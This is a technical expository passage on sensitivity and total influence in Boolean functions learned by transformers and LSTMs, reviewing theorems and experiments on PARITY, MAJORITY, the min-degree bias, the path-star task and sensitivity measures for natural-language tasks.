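| MEAN | −0.00002 (not statistically significant) |

For PARITY, sharpness rose to about 1 near length 30, matching the value in the theorem. The theorem doesn't explain this match, because its proof relies on bounds that restrict nothing at length 30 and it concerns only vanishingly small changes to the weights. The experiment made much larger changes, since noise of 0.02 on each of the more than 130,000 weights in the attention matrices alone moves the network a distance of more than 7. The experiment directly shows that PARITY networks are much less robust to moderate noise than the others, and that this difference grows with length.

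At longer lengths, where training on PARITY was not feasible, sharpness rose with length for MAJORITY networks but showed little trend for FIRST and MEAN. These networks had a width of 4, far below the $12L$ the theorem requires.

Hahn and Rofin also tracked sharpness during training on PARITY at length 25, averaging over 39 successful runs. Sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero and then declined, but after 100,000 steps it was still well above the level that networks trained on the less sensitive functions reach quickly. The solution seems to lie in a narrow minimum of the loss, which fits the difficulty of finding it by gradient descent.

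Fragility might also affect which function a network learns when several fit the training data. Hahn and Rofin drew random functions of 10 bits, trained a transformer on the correct outputs for 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings, and had it label the rest. Because the labels are random, the training examples carry no information about the hidden ones, so any pattern in the network's answers reflects its own bias. The completed functions had lower total influence than the original ones, and the difference was largest with 128 examples.

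They then trained fresh transformers on all 1,024 strings, some on the original functions and some on the completed ones. Sharpness was lower for the completed functions, as expected if training favours flat solutions. This does not show that flatness caused the choice, because a third property that makes a function easy to fit could lower both sharpness and total influence.

### Why intermediate steps help

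PARITY becomes easy when a model can write the running parity on a scratchpad. The parity $t_i$ of the first $i$ tokens equals $t_{i-1}x_i$, so each step depends on only two tokens and has total influence at most 2, regardless of the string's length.

Theorem 7 of Hahn and Rofin generalises this to any finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and is always in one of finitely many states. The next state depends only on the current state and the current symbol. With 8 states and 4 symbols, the current state and symbol take 3 + 2 = 5 bits, so each bit of the next state has total influence at most 5. Theorem 6 then no longer implies any sharpness. Hahn and Rofin trained an encoder-decoder transformer to compute PARITY step by step, and its sharpness stayed low and increased little up to about 300 bits.

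This removes one obstacle to learning but doesn't prove that learning succeeds. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, try to prove that it does. They construct a small transformer, without layer normalisation, for functions with $\omega$ nonzero Fourier terms of degree $D$. Around this solution, the total curvature of the loss is at most of order $\omega D^3$. They then assume that training finds a network that fits the data, with weights and sharpness no larger than those of the construction. Under this assumption, they use PAC-Bayes theory to bound the trained network's test error based on the flatness of the solution.

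The assumption held easily in experiments on functions of degree 1 to 5, where both the sharpness and the weights of trained networks were about a hundred times smaller than in the construction. The gap between training and test error also grew faster than linearly with degree, as the bound predicts. But the guarantee is only useful in practice if part of the bound is measured numerically. For one class of functions with ten pairwise products on 20 tokens, it is then informative with 8,192 examples, compared with about two billion using the proof alone.

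For PARITY, Lintilhac and Shaikh get an error bound that grows exponentially with length in a single pass and linearly when the model uses intermediate steps. The second bound is not purely linear, because its exponent also contains terms that grow with length. A large upper bound on the single-pass error also does not prove that the error is large.

### The sensitivity profile

Theorem 6 describes the neighbourhood of a network that already computes a sensitive function. To study how likely random weights are to give such a network, Kövér and colleagues use the sensitivity profile, which counts, for each $k$, the strings at which a function has sensitivity exactly $k$. The profiles of four example functions on strings of length 5 are as follows.

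| Function | $k=0$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ | $k=5$ | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 5 |
| MAJORITY | 12 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1.875 |
| FIRST | 0 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 26 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3125 |

The profile contains more information than its average, the total influence. MAJORITY has a higher total influence than FIRST, but it has many strings at which no single flip changes the output, whereas FIRST has none.

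The main theorem of Kövér and colleagues concerns the strings in the first column. Draw all the weights of a transformer uniformly from a bounded region, keep the token embeddings and positional encodings fixed, and set $\varepsilon = 0$. With probability 1, the resulting network has at least

$$n^{\frac{d-1}{2L} - 5}$$

strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length $n$. Sensitivity zero means here that no single flip takes the output from one side of the margin to the other. It follows that if a function has fewer such strings, almost every weight setting fails to recognise it with a margin once the strings are long enough. This applies to PARITY, to FIRST, and to the parity of any fixed set of tokens, none of which has a single string of sensitivity zero.

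A claim about "almost every" weight setting allows exceptions, as long as the set of exceptions has zero volume. Chiang and Cholak's PARITY network is one such exception.

### How the proof works

The proof starts with one string $x$ and random weights. In each layer, consider the bias that the network adds just before normalisation, and hold everything that comes earlier fixed. The normalisation factor exceeds $1/\eta$ only if the entries of the resulting vector have a standard deviation below $\eta$, and for this the bias must fall inside a thin cylinder. The shape is a cylinder because adding the same number to all entries leaves the standard deviation unchanged. If each entry of the bias is uniform between $-\rho$ and $\rho$, Kövér and colleagues bound the probability by

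$$\left(\frac{\sqrt d\,\eta}{\rho}\right)^{d-1} .$$

They choose $\eta = n^{-\zeta/(2L)}$ with $\zeta$ slightly below 1. There are $n+1$ positions, $L$ layers, and $n+1$ strings made up of $x$ and its neighbours. Adding up the probabilities, the chance of a larger factor at any of them is of order

$$n^{\,2 - (d-1)\zeta/(2L)} .$$

If no such factor occurs, the blowup at each of these strings is at most of order $n^{\zeta/2}$. A flip changes the output by at most a constant times the product of two blowups divided by $n$, which is at most of order $n^{\zeta - 1}$. This bound tends to zero, and once it is below $2\xi$, where $\xi$ is the margin, no flip at $x$ can reverse the answer.

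The last step extends this from one string to many. For any $K$ strings of length $n$, the chance that the argument fails for at least one of them is at most $K$ times the chance for a single string. With $K = n^{(d-1)/(2L)-5}$, this bound is of order $n^{-3}$ when $\zeta$ is close to 1. The sum of these chances over all lengths is finite, so by the Borel-Cantelli lemma, for almost every weight setting the argument fails at only finitely many lengths.

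The theorem holds only for sufficiently large $n$. For $d = 4096$ and $L = 32$, it guarantees about $n^{59}$ strings, which is more than the total number of strings, $2^n$, up to length 534. The theorem can therefore hold only at longer lengths, and the proof requires much longer strings still. With biases between −1 and 1, the bound on the probability falls below 1 only for strings of more than $10^{115}$ tokens. Using the exact volume of the ball that forms the cylinder's cross-section lowers this to about $10^{20}$, which is still far beyond any context window.

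Kövér and colleagues also prove a version for Gaussian weights, but it requires a very narrow distribution, with variance $1/(20M)$ for a network with $M$ weights. For a million weights, the standard deviation is about 0.0002, compared with about 0.09 in a common initialisation for a layer of width 128. They expect the result to extend to standard initialisations.

### The MAJORITY conjecture

The theorem does not exclude MAJORITY, because the number of strings on which MAJORITY has sensitivity zero grows exponentially. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weight settings that recognise MAJORITY with a margin have positive volume. They cite their finding that transformers learn MAJORITY reliably at length 100.

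Their own lemma about a single string refutes the conjecture for networks with $d - 1 > 4L$. For each length $n$, we can fix one string in which some token is pivotal for MAJORITY. A setting that recognises MAJORITY must change its output by at least $2\xi$ when this token flips. By the lemma, only a share of order $n^{2-(d-1)\zeta/(2L)}$ of all settings can do so, which tends to zero as $n$ grows. A setting that recognises MAJORITY at every length must belong to this share at every length, so the set of such settings has zero volume. The same argument works for any function that is non-constant at arbitrarily large lengths.

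The same lemma gives a better count of insensitive strings. Since it holds for each string separately, the expected share of strings with nonzero sensitivity is also of order $n^{2-(d-1)\zeta/(2L)}$. If $d - 1 > 6L$, the Borel-Cantelli lemma then shows that almost every setting has sensitivity zero at nearly all of the $2^n$ strings once $n$ is large. Kövér and colleagues had suspected from their experiments that the number of insensitive strings grows exponentially, but left the question open.

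At any single length $n$, however, if a network recognises a function with some margin, a small enough change in its weights leaves all $2^n$ answers correct, so the weight settings that compute the function fill a positive volume. This is true of both PARITY and MAJORITY, and for both the volume shrinks to zero as strings get longer. The difference between an easy function and a hard one must therefore lie in how fast the volume shrinks or how easily training finds what is left of it, neither of which the theorem addresses.

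### Is FIRST hard for transformers?

The two theories seem to conflict over FIRST. According to Kövér and colleagues, almost no weight setting recognises it on long strings. But Hahn and Rofin say that transformers learn it easily, and their bounds require neither a large blowup nor a sharp minimum for it.

The 2026 theorem and the 2024 bound are both right because they make different assumptions about the network. The theorem requires one network with bounded weights to handle strings of every length, so the network's attention on token 1 fades as the strings grow. Only layer normalisation could restore the signal, but its factors are too small for almost all weights. The 2024 bound allows a different network at each length $n$, with first-layer scores that grow as $\log n$.

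For a model with a maximum input length, the second description is more useful, because training only has to find scores that are large enough for that length. Theorem 6 still applies to PARITY when the weights vary with length, as long as the constant $C$ from the blowup bound stays bounded. Larger scores in the first layer leave $C$ unchanged, so increasing them with length does not avoid the theorem.

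Total influence is therefore a better predictor of what transformers learn at ordinary lengths than the number of strings with sensitivity zero, which puts FIRST in the same class as PARITY.

### Random and trained networks at length 100

Kövér and colleagues also measured sensitivity profiles directly. They initialised transformers with 2 to 6 layers and widths from 16 to 1,024 using four schemes: uniform weights, Gaussian weights, and the uniform and Gaussian versions of Xavier initialisation, which scales the weights to the layer's size. For each scheme, they tested 500 networks on samples of 10,000 strings of length 100. Under all four schemes, the vast majority of strings had sensitivity at or near zero.

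In a Boolean function chosen uniformly at random, by contrast, each string has sensitivity zero with probability $2^{-n}$. The expected number of such strings among all $2^n$ is therefore one, and there is a 37% chance of none. The low sensitivity of random transformers is thus a property of the architecture, not of Boolean functions in general.

The networks in the experiment used a small positive $\varepsilon$, for which the simpler $1/n$ bound already implies that sensitivity vanishes on long strings, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem's special case. The profile also doesn't measure how varied the outputs are, because a network that gives the same answer to nearly every string has sensitivity zero almost everywhere too.

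They then trained transformers on 10,000 strings of length 100. Every network trained on FIRST or MAJORITY learned the function perfectly. Their sensitivity profiles had the right shape, with all strings at 1 for FIRST, and strings at 0 and around 50 for MAJORITY. Networks trained on PARITY had more high-sensitivity strings than untrained ones, but did not reach the correct profile. Networks trained on the parity or majority of 5, 10, 20 or 50 of the 100 tokens followed the same pattern as those trained on the full functions. Some networks trained on random labels for strings of length 40 could not fit the training data, and these had average sensitivities close to zero.

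MAJORITY and FIRST both have zero volume in the limit, yet the networks handled them easily. This fits the view that a function's volume at a given length matters more than its volume in the limit.

### From random weights to training

Training does not draw weights at random, so it can, and often does, end up in a region of tiny or zero volume. In a model with a single weight $w$ that predicts $wx$, the setting $w = 2$ has zero volume, yet gradient descent on data from $y = 2x$ gets arbitrarily close to it. A close approximation is good enough for most purposes, but not for PARITY on long strings, because by Theorem 6 even a tiny random error in the weights ruins the answers. Rarity and fragility together are therefore a stronger argument than rarity alone.

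Kövér and colleagues give a Bayesian argument that their result carries over to training. If learning means updating a probability distribution over weights, then a set of weights that starts with probability zero stays at zero, whatever the data. They acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian, but cite Buzaglo and colleagues (2024), who showed that a random network that fits the training data needs fewer examples to generalise when a larger volume of weights computes the target function.

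This argument works better with volumes at a fixed length than with the theorem. The settings that are correct at every length have zero volume, but no finite set of training strings can test whether a setting is correct at every length. At the lengths in the data, every function that some setting recognises with some margin has positive volume, and Bayesian updating can find it given enough examples. When Kövér and colleagues call functions without insensitive strings "provably unlearnable", the claim can only apply to a single network's behaviour on strings of unlimited length. They acknowledge that the threshold may lie beyond the lengths used in practice.

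Experiments in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) suggest that transformers struggle with PARITY because training has difficulty finding a solution. The experiments trained four-layer transformers of width 256 on a range of tasks, with inputs of size 8 to 256 and up to 65,536 examples. On PARITY, the networks failed to fit even the training data. If the only problem were a bias towards simpler functions, they could still have memorised the training examples and failed on new ones. Their failure on the training set suggests an obstacle to optimisation, which is expected if the solutions are narrow and hard to find. Hahn and Rofin note that their theorem describes the loss landscape and not the path that training takes through it.

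In the same experiments, networks learned MAJORITY and parities of a few fixed tokens. Some networks trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 also solved these tasks on larger inputs, in tests up to size 256. The theorem of Kövér and colleagues rules out such sparse parities in the limit, just as it rules out FIRST, but the experiments showed no sign of this at the lengths tested.

Altabaa and colleagues also tested a rule that classifies a task as hard if its total influence grows in proportion to $n$. For tasks learned and tested at the same input size, the rule correctly predicted whether the networks would succeed in six of nine cases. In the other three, the networks failed to learn tasks that the rule did not classify as hard: adding binary numbers, and two tasks that require looking up several listed positions and combining their values. Hahn and Rofin's theory does not cover such cases,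 since it gives a reason why sensitive functions are hard but no reason why other functions should be easy.

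## The sensitivity of the functions that trained networks learn

The limits on total influence concern transformers. They don't apply to LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are recurrent networks that read one token at a time and can track PARITY at any length. Even so, in one of the earlier measurements of a preference for low sensitivity, *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) found that LSTMs have this preference both with random weights and during training.

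They gave LSTMs random weights and turned the numerical output on 7-bit strings into a yes-or-no answer, choosing the threshold that made the two answers as evenly balanced as possible. Without this balancing, many networks might have had low sensitivity because they gave nearly every string the same answer. They measured a version of block sensitivity that adds up how much the output varies when one redraws each of several disjoint groups of tokens. It equals 7 for PARITY and is close to 4.5 for almost every function drawn uniformly at random. The LSTMs consistently had lower values.

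In a second experiment, the LSTMs had to fit functions of 7, 10 or 15 bits with a chosen total influence. For each target value $i$, Hahn and colleagues drew functions whose Fourier weight lies entirely on degrees $i-1$, $i$ and $i+1$. The LSTMs fitted the low-sensitivity functions perfectly in fewer than 100,000 steps, but did little better than chance on the high-sensitivity ones after 100,000 steps. Training and test strings came from the same full set, so the experiment measures fitting and not generalisation.

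The number of values needed to describe a function doesn't explain why the hard functions were harder. With 15 bits, a function at the top of the range has 16 possible coefficients (degrees 14 and 15), while one at the bottom has 121 (degrees 0 to 2). High sensitivity alone doesn't make a function hard for an LSTM either, since LSTMs learned even PARITY easily in later experiments.

### Transformers and LSTMs compared

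*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports those experiments. It measures sensitivity as total influence divided by input length, so PARITY scores 1 and a typical random function scores 1/2. With large random weights, most transformers had very low sensitivity on 20-bit strings, while LSTMs scored higher but still below 1/2. With the smaller weights common in practice, both kinds of network had low sensitivity, and transformers scored lower than LSTMs. Making the transformers wider or the strings longer reduced the transformers' sensitivity further, whereas LSTMs stayed quite sensitive at lengths up to 200.

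Bhattamishra and colleagues noticed that transformers with large random weights behave much like hard-attention networks, whose total influence is at most a power of $\log n$. This may be part of the explanation, but the proven bound is far too loose to restrict total influence at 20 bits.

To see how training affects sensitivity, they labelled 1,000 random 40-bit strings by coin flip and trained both kinds of network until they fitted every label. The chance that the set contains any two strings differing in just one bit is about 1 in 55,000. The labels therefore give almost no direct information about the effect of flipping a single bit, and the measured sensitivity reflects how a network labels strings it has not seen. Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures but ended much lower in transformers.

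The clearest difference appeared when there was a rule to find. The table shows results for 40-bit strings with 30,000 training examples.

| Task | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY of all 40 tokens | struggles even to fit the training data | generalises well |
| PARITY of 4 hidden positions | generalises well | fits the training data, but is near chance on new strings |

Transformers still learned the four-token rule when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. They also learned despite noisy labels when the answer was a single token or the majority of five, while LSTMs fell below 75% accuracy on the longer strings.

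In another test, the first bit of a 30-bit string determined whether the label was the parity of all the bits or of only four. The LSTMs fitted all the training data, but on new strings they were right on nearly all of the full-parity cases and half of the four-bit ones. Transformers were right on nearly all of the four-bit cases and half of the full-parity ones. Their training accuracy stopped at about 75%, as one would expect from a network that learns half of the task and guesses on the rest.

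An LSTM needs to store only one bit to compute full PARITY, but to compute the parity of four particular positions it must also track its position in the string. Different functions therefore suit different architectures, and total influence predicts difficulty much better for transformers than for LSTMs.

Even for transformers, total influence alone does not determine whether a trained network generalises well. The parity of $k$ tokens has total influence $k$ at any input length, yet transformers that could learn it for 4 positions out of 40 did not generalise well with 5 out of 100. The number of possible sets of positions rises from 91,390 to about 75 million, and the number of steps that gradient-based training needs is known to grow at least as fast as a power of the input length $n$ whose exponent is proportional to $k$. The number of training examples also matters. For 4 positions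 out of 40, 2,500 examples could be enough, but with 1,000 the transformers overfitted in every run.

### Are low-sensitivity functions simply common?

If most Boolean functions had low sensitivity, a network that picked any function fitting its training data would usually end up with one, and no preference would be needed to explain the results. The share of such functions is easy to check. For a uniformly random function of $n$ bits, total influence has mean $n/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n/2^{n+1}}$. For $n = 20$, that is a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.003. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard bound for quantities that depend on many independent choices, gives

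$$\Pr\big[I(f) \le n/4\big] \le e^{-2^n/32},$$

so fewer than one in $10^{14{,}000}$ functions of 20 bits has a total influence of 5 or less.

There are also exactly as many functions with very high sensitivity as with very low. Multiplying $f$ by PARITY makes every pivotal token non-pivotal and vice versa, so it changes the total influence from $I(f)$ to $n - I(f)$ and pairs each low-sensitivity function with a high-sensitivity one. The number of functions at each end of the range therefore can't explain why a network would end up at one end rather than the other.

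Many settings of a network's weights compute low-sensitivity functions, which could well be why trained networks tend to learn them. Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled 10 million small LSTMs on 5-bit strings and found PARITY about once in 30,000 draws, whereas a uniformly random function would be PARITY less than once in two billion draws. They did not find it in 10 million transformers, so with 95% confidence its frequency among transformers is below about 1 in 3 million, or a hundredth of its frequency among LSTMs. But the sample is too small to tell whether PARITY is rarer among random transformers than among all functions.

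As in the Bayesian argument of Kövér and colleagues, these frequencies matter only to the extent that training resembles drawing weights at random. Some experiments on other networks support this comparison, but it can't be the whole explanation. With standard initial weights, LSTMs also start at low sensitivity, yet overfit the four-token parity and learn functions far more sensitive than the correct one. Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the bias does not directly explain why transformers succeed on such tasks.

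### Low degree and total influence

A more specific proposal is that networks prefer functions of low degree. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied training sets that never contain certain combinations of tokens. Many functions fit such data equally well and differ only on strings with those combinations.

A function's degree profile lists its Fourier weight at each degree, from highest to lowest. One function counts as simpler than another if it has less weight at the first degree where their profiles differ. The min-degree interpolator is the simplest function that fits the data.

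Suppose the correct answer is $x_1x_2$, but the training data contain no string where both tokens are −1. The functions below all agree on the other three combinations. The last column shows total influence divided by variance.

| Function | Output when both are −1 | Variance | Total influence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | +1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| AND of the two tokens | −1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 |
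| $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | −3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The min-degree interpolator is $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. Abbe and colleagues embedded the two tokens in 15-token strings and trained a transformer encoder on all the permitted strings. The encoder learned almost exactly this function. A preference for the smallest total influence would have led it to learn AND instead.

The ratio in the last column explains why the two measures usually agree. By the Fourier formula for total influence, this ratio is the average degree of the function's non-constant part. Total influence on its own also grows with the size of the outputs, and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ has larger outputs than the other two functions. The conflict disappears for classification, because thresholding $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ at zero gives AND, which has half the total influence of $x_1x_2$.

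The average still leaves out much of the profile. A function with 1% of its weight at degree 10 and the rest at degree 1 has an average degree of 1.09, but by its degree profile it is more complex than a function with all its weight at degree 9.

Abbe and colleagues proved that certain simpler models learn the min-degree interpolator. One is the random features model, a network with fixed random hidden units in which training changes only the output weights. With $n$ input tokens, a typical hidden unit has a squared Fourier coefficient of order $n^{-k}$ on a product of $k$ tokens, so the output weights need a squared norm of order $n^k$ to express that product. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest-norm output weights that fit the training data, so it uses a lower-degree product wherever one fits.

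For transformers, the evidence is mostly experimental. In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for a simplified transformer without softmax, in a setting where it trains like a linear model. They showed that the model learns products of lower degree at least as fast as products of higher degree. The result only compares even degrees with even degrees and odd with odd, so it doesn't show whether the model learns single tokens before pairs.

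The preference also depends on the architecture. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on the product of the first two tokens of a 16-bit string, with the first token always +1. The min-degree interpolator is then the second token alone. An encoder learned this function. A transformer with masking of later positions and no positional encodings instead put a coefficient of 0.55 on the product, and adding positional encodings reduced that coefficient to 0.17. For most other placements of the two tokens, the coefficient was close to zero with or without positional encodings.

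### Why a few relevant tokens need few examples

A function of a few tokens has low degree and low total influence, but we can't determine from either fact how many examples a transformer needs to learn it. Bhattamishra and colleagues derived a general guarantee from maximum sensitivity. If no string has more than $k$ pivotal tokens, the function's values on all strings within $2k$ flips of any one string determine the rest. For 40 tokens and $k = 4$, this requires the values on about 100 million strings, whereas 2,500 examples were sometimes enough in practice.

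A much better bound in terms of input length comes from the structure of attention. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, counted how many noticeably different functions an attention head with bounded weights can compute on $m$ sample inputs of $n$ tokens. Treating two functions as the same if their outputs are always within $\varepsilon$, they found

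$$\log(\text{number of functions}) \le \frac{C\log(mn)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to smaller logarithmic factors, where $C$ depends on the width and the size of the weights.

The number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy depends on the sequence length only through its logarithm, because of a property of softmax. If every attention score changes by at most $\eta$, the attention weights change by at most $2\eta$ in total, however many positions there are. So it is enough to approximate each of the $mn$ scores separately, and the logarithm of the number of approximations needed grows only with $\log(mn)$. Going from a thousand tokens to a million doubles $\log n$, so it roughly doubles the number of examples.

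This helps only if the bounded weights can express the function. In Edelman and colleagues' construction for a function of $s$ tokens, the head spreads its attention evenly over the $s$ relevant positions, and an MLP looks up the answer. The query weights must grow with $\log n$, as they must for any head that singles out a few tokens in a long input. An arbitrary function may need MLP weights of order $2^s$, but functions that depend only on the number of 1s, such as AND and PARITY, need much smaller weights.

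They tested the prediction on the AND of three hidden positions. The number of examples needed grew more slowly than the input length. With 400 positions, a transformer overfitted on 100 examples but found the right function with 200. No method could reliably find the function with fewer than 24 examples, since there are about 10.6 million possible triples of positions and each label provides at most one bit of information.

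If the positional encodings are trained, the bound may grow linearly with the length. The guarantee also covers only the number of examples, not the computation needed to find the right weights. A small sample contains enough information to learn the parity of a few hidden positions, but the search can still take very long.

Degree and Fourier sparsity give another kind of bound, the flatness-based guarantee of Lintilhac and Shaikh. For a function made up of $\omega$ products of $D$ tokens each, with $\omega \le n$, the bound on the error with $m$ examples is, apart from constants and a remainder term that they estimate numerically,

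$$\sigma^2\,\omega D^3 + \sqrt{\frac{D^3 + \omega D\log^2 n}{\sigma^2 m}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of a random change in the weights. A small $\sigma$ keeps the first term low but raises the second. With the best choice, the bound is of order

$$\left(\frac{\omega D^3\,(D^3 + \omega D\log^2 n)}{m}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Halving it takes eight times as many examples. The required number of examples again depends on input length only through a logarithm, but doubling the degree can increase that number up to 64-fold.

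A function is sparse here if it contains few products, even if it depends on many tokens. PARITY consists of a single product, so only its degree makes it difficult under this bound. MAJORITY on an odd number of tokens contains every product of odd size, $2^{n-1}$ in all, and the bound does not cover it for $n$ above 2. Transformers still learn MAJORITY on 100 tokens perfectly, so functions with few products are only some of the functions they learn easily.

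### Images and text

Vasudeva and colleagues extended the comparison to real data. They added Gaussian noise to one token at a time and recorded how often the predicted class changed. They added the noise to the vector that represents a token in text, or to a small image patch, which is what a vision transformer uses as a token. The table gives sensitivity on the training data at the end of training. The last two rows are for tasks in which the network decides whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing.

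| Data | Transformers | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.0014 and 0.0050 | 0.083 (ResNet-18), 0.083 (ConvMixer), 0.367 (DenseNet-121) |
| Fashion-MNIST images | 0.0098 | 0.045 (convolutional), 0.051 and 0.056 (MLPs) |
| ImageNet images, pretrained models | 0.019 | 0.034 (ConvNext) |
| MRPC sentence pairs | 0.002 | 0.15 (LSTM) |
| QQP question pairs | 0.03 | 0.09 (LSTM) |

The amount of noise differed between datasets, so only values in the same row are comparable. On CIFAR-10, all the networks reached similar training accuracy. ConvMixer also divides images into patches but has no attention, which suggests that patches alone do not produce the low values. Sensitivity also varies a great deal within one family of networks, as the gap between the convolutional networks ResNet and DenseNet shows.

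For text, the evidence is mixed. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on two sets of film reviews and found no tendency for the transformers to be less sensitive than the LSTMs. Their tests included swapping words for random ones, whereas Vasudeva and colleagues normalised the token vectors before adding noise. With only two datasets in each study, it's unclear whether the task or the measure explains the disagreement.

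A function can also have low sensitivity while depending on many tokens. Vasudeva and colleagues built artificial data in which a network could classify a text either by one rare marker word or by the majority among many common words. In two settings, a small attention model used the less sensitive rule. It relied on the marker when the marker appeared three times per text, so that replacing one copy did not change that rule's output. When the marker appeared only once and the common words had a clear majority, the model used the common words instead.

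Low sensitivity seems to make networks more robust. On CIFAR-10 images with 14 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, the vision transformers outperformed the two convolutional networks on almost all of the corruptions. Training a transformer to give the same output when one patch contains noise reduced its sensitivity and made it more robust, especially to noise and blur. Part of this gain is expected, since the network was trained on noise.

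The same training also led to a flatter minimum. Vasudeva and colleagues added random noise to the weights and found that the training reduced the average change in the output from 39.2 to 9.0, and the share of predictions that changed from 53% to 40%. The second comparison is more informative because scaling down the outputs is enough to shrink the first number.

Measuring sensitivity can reveal progress that doesn't show up in accuracy. A small transformer learning addition modulo 113 fitted its training data by epoch 500, but its accuracy on new sums stayed low until about epoch 9,800. Its sensitivity had been falling steadily since epoch 3,000.

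### When the preference does harm

A preference for simple functions helps when the correct function is simple, but hurts when a simpler function also fits the training data. The example of $x_1x_2$ without (−1, −1) shows the harm on a small scale. The network learns PARITY on two tokens from strings with at most one −1, and it outputs −3 instead of +1 on the missing string.

For longer strings the errors can be enormous. Abbe and colleagues proved that if the training strings contain at most $r$ tokens equal to −1, some function of degree at most $r$ fits them all. For PARITY on $n$ tokens with $r < n$, the mean squared error of this function is larger than

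$$\binom{n-1}{r}^2 .$$

With $n = 15$ and $r = 6$, that error is about 9 million, whereas always answering 0 gives an error of 1. If we think of the number of −1s as the length of the problem, this helps to explain why networks trained on short problems fail on longer ones. When Abbe and colleagues trained MLPs on such data, the networks learned less of the full product and more low-degree terms as the limit $r$ decreased.

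*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves a similar result for short strings padded with +1s. The min-degree interpolator does not depend on the padded positions. If it did, replacing those tokens with the constant 1 would give a simpler function that fits the training data equally well. The interpolator therefore fails on longer inputs whenever the correct output depends on the added tokens.

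The same preference can help if the training data get harder over time. Abbe and colleagues first trained an MLP on strings with at most one −1, then at most two, and so on up to 30. At each stage, the simplest function that fits the data contains the products from the stage before, so the network can build PARITY gradually. The network learned PARITY on 30 tokens this way, but the same network trained without the curriculum failed even with 100,000 examples.

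### The path-star task

Researchers have also considered whether sensitivity explains why small language models fail at the path-star task. In this task, a graph has several arms of equal length leading from a start node. The model is given all the edges in random order, the start node, and a target node at the end of one arm, and must write the path from start to target. The only hard part is choosing the first node after the start. Replacing the target with the end of another arm changes the correct choice, even though every edge stays the same.

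Small decoder-only models trained in the usual way pick the right arm no more often than by chance. During training their input includes the correct path so far, so they can predict each later node by looking up a single edge. Only the first node requires them to trace the arm back from the target, and it is just one token in each example.

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) examined the conjecture that the task is hard because the answer is so sensitive to the target token. If so, naming several nodes of the correct arm in the question should help, since the answer would no longer depend on a single token. This did make the task learnable on small graphs. But naming just one node, chosen at random from the arm, worked better, even though the answer still depended on a single token.

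Frydenlund therefore credits the improvement to a range of easier subtasks. The model needs only one edge when the named node is next to the start, and two when it is two steps away. Training on these cases teaches the model parts of the search that the full task requires. The benefit was fragile, since only 3 of 20 runs succeeded with a fixed training set, more possible node names and the question placed after the graph.

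Frydenlund leaves the sensitivity conjecture open, because naming several nodes may have added noise that hid a benefit. But strong dependence on one token is weak evidence of high total influence. For example, FIRST depends on one token as strongly as possible, and transformers learn it easily. In the path-star task, the model must also follow a chain of edges to determine what the target token implies, and total influence does not measure the length of that chain.

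## Measuring sensitivity on natural language tasks

In the path-star task, a simple rule determines the correct answer, so we can work out how it depends on each token. No such rule exists for the sentiment of a film review. Also, unlike a bit, a word has many possible replacements, and one chosen at random often doesn't fit the words around it. Replacing "gorgeous" with "boring" in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" gives a phrase that hardly anyone would write, and its correct label has little bearing on how hard real reviews are to classify.

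In the 2021 paper that includes their LSTM experiments, Hahn and colleagues dealt with these problems by drawing the replacements from a language model. They wanted to measure how sensitive a task's correct answers are and find out whether sensitive tasks are harder to learn.

### Resampling groups of words

Let $f(x)$ be the correct label of a text $x$, on a scale from −1 to +1, and let $P$ be a group of word positions. The subset sensitivity of $P$ is the variance of the label when we redraw the words in $P$ and keep the others:

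$$s(f,x,P) = \mathrm{Var}\big(f(X) \,\big|\, X_j = x_j \text{ for all } j \notin P\big).$$

The random text $X$ follows the distribution of the task's real inputs, so likely replacements count more than unlikely ones. For single words, *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020) had already used the square root of this variance to explain classifiers' decisions.

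Block sensitivity is the largest total over all ways of splitting the text into separate groups:

$$bs(f,x) = \max_{P_1, \dots, P_m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s(f,x,P_i).$$

Block sensitivity on bits is the number of groups that can change the output, but on language tasks it is the sum of the output's variance for each group. Each variance is at most 1, so a block sensitivity above 2 requires at least three groups.

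Two film reviews from the SST-2 dataset show why groups are necessary. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", ten replacements drawn for "funny" included "bleak", "true" and "honest". A sentiment model scored the resulting sentences −1 (twice), −0.2 (twice), 0.13, 0.5, 0.9 and +1 (three times). These rounded scores have a variance of 0.57, and Hahn and colleagues report 0.58. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", every replacement drawn for "gorgeous" left the score at +1, so the variance is 0. The other two adjectives make a negative word unlikely there.

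Redrawing all three adjectives together can make the second review negative, as in "a farce of ideas squanders this movie". Hahn and colleagues found no other sensitive group in the sentence, whose block sensitivity is 0.93. That value is close to the maximum for one group, so the redrawn sentences must be split fairly evenly between positive and negative.

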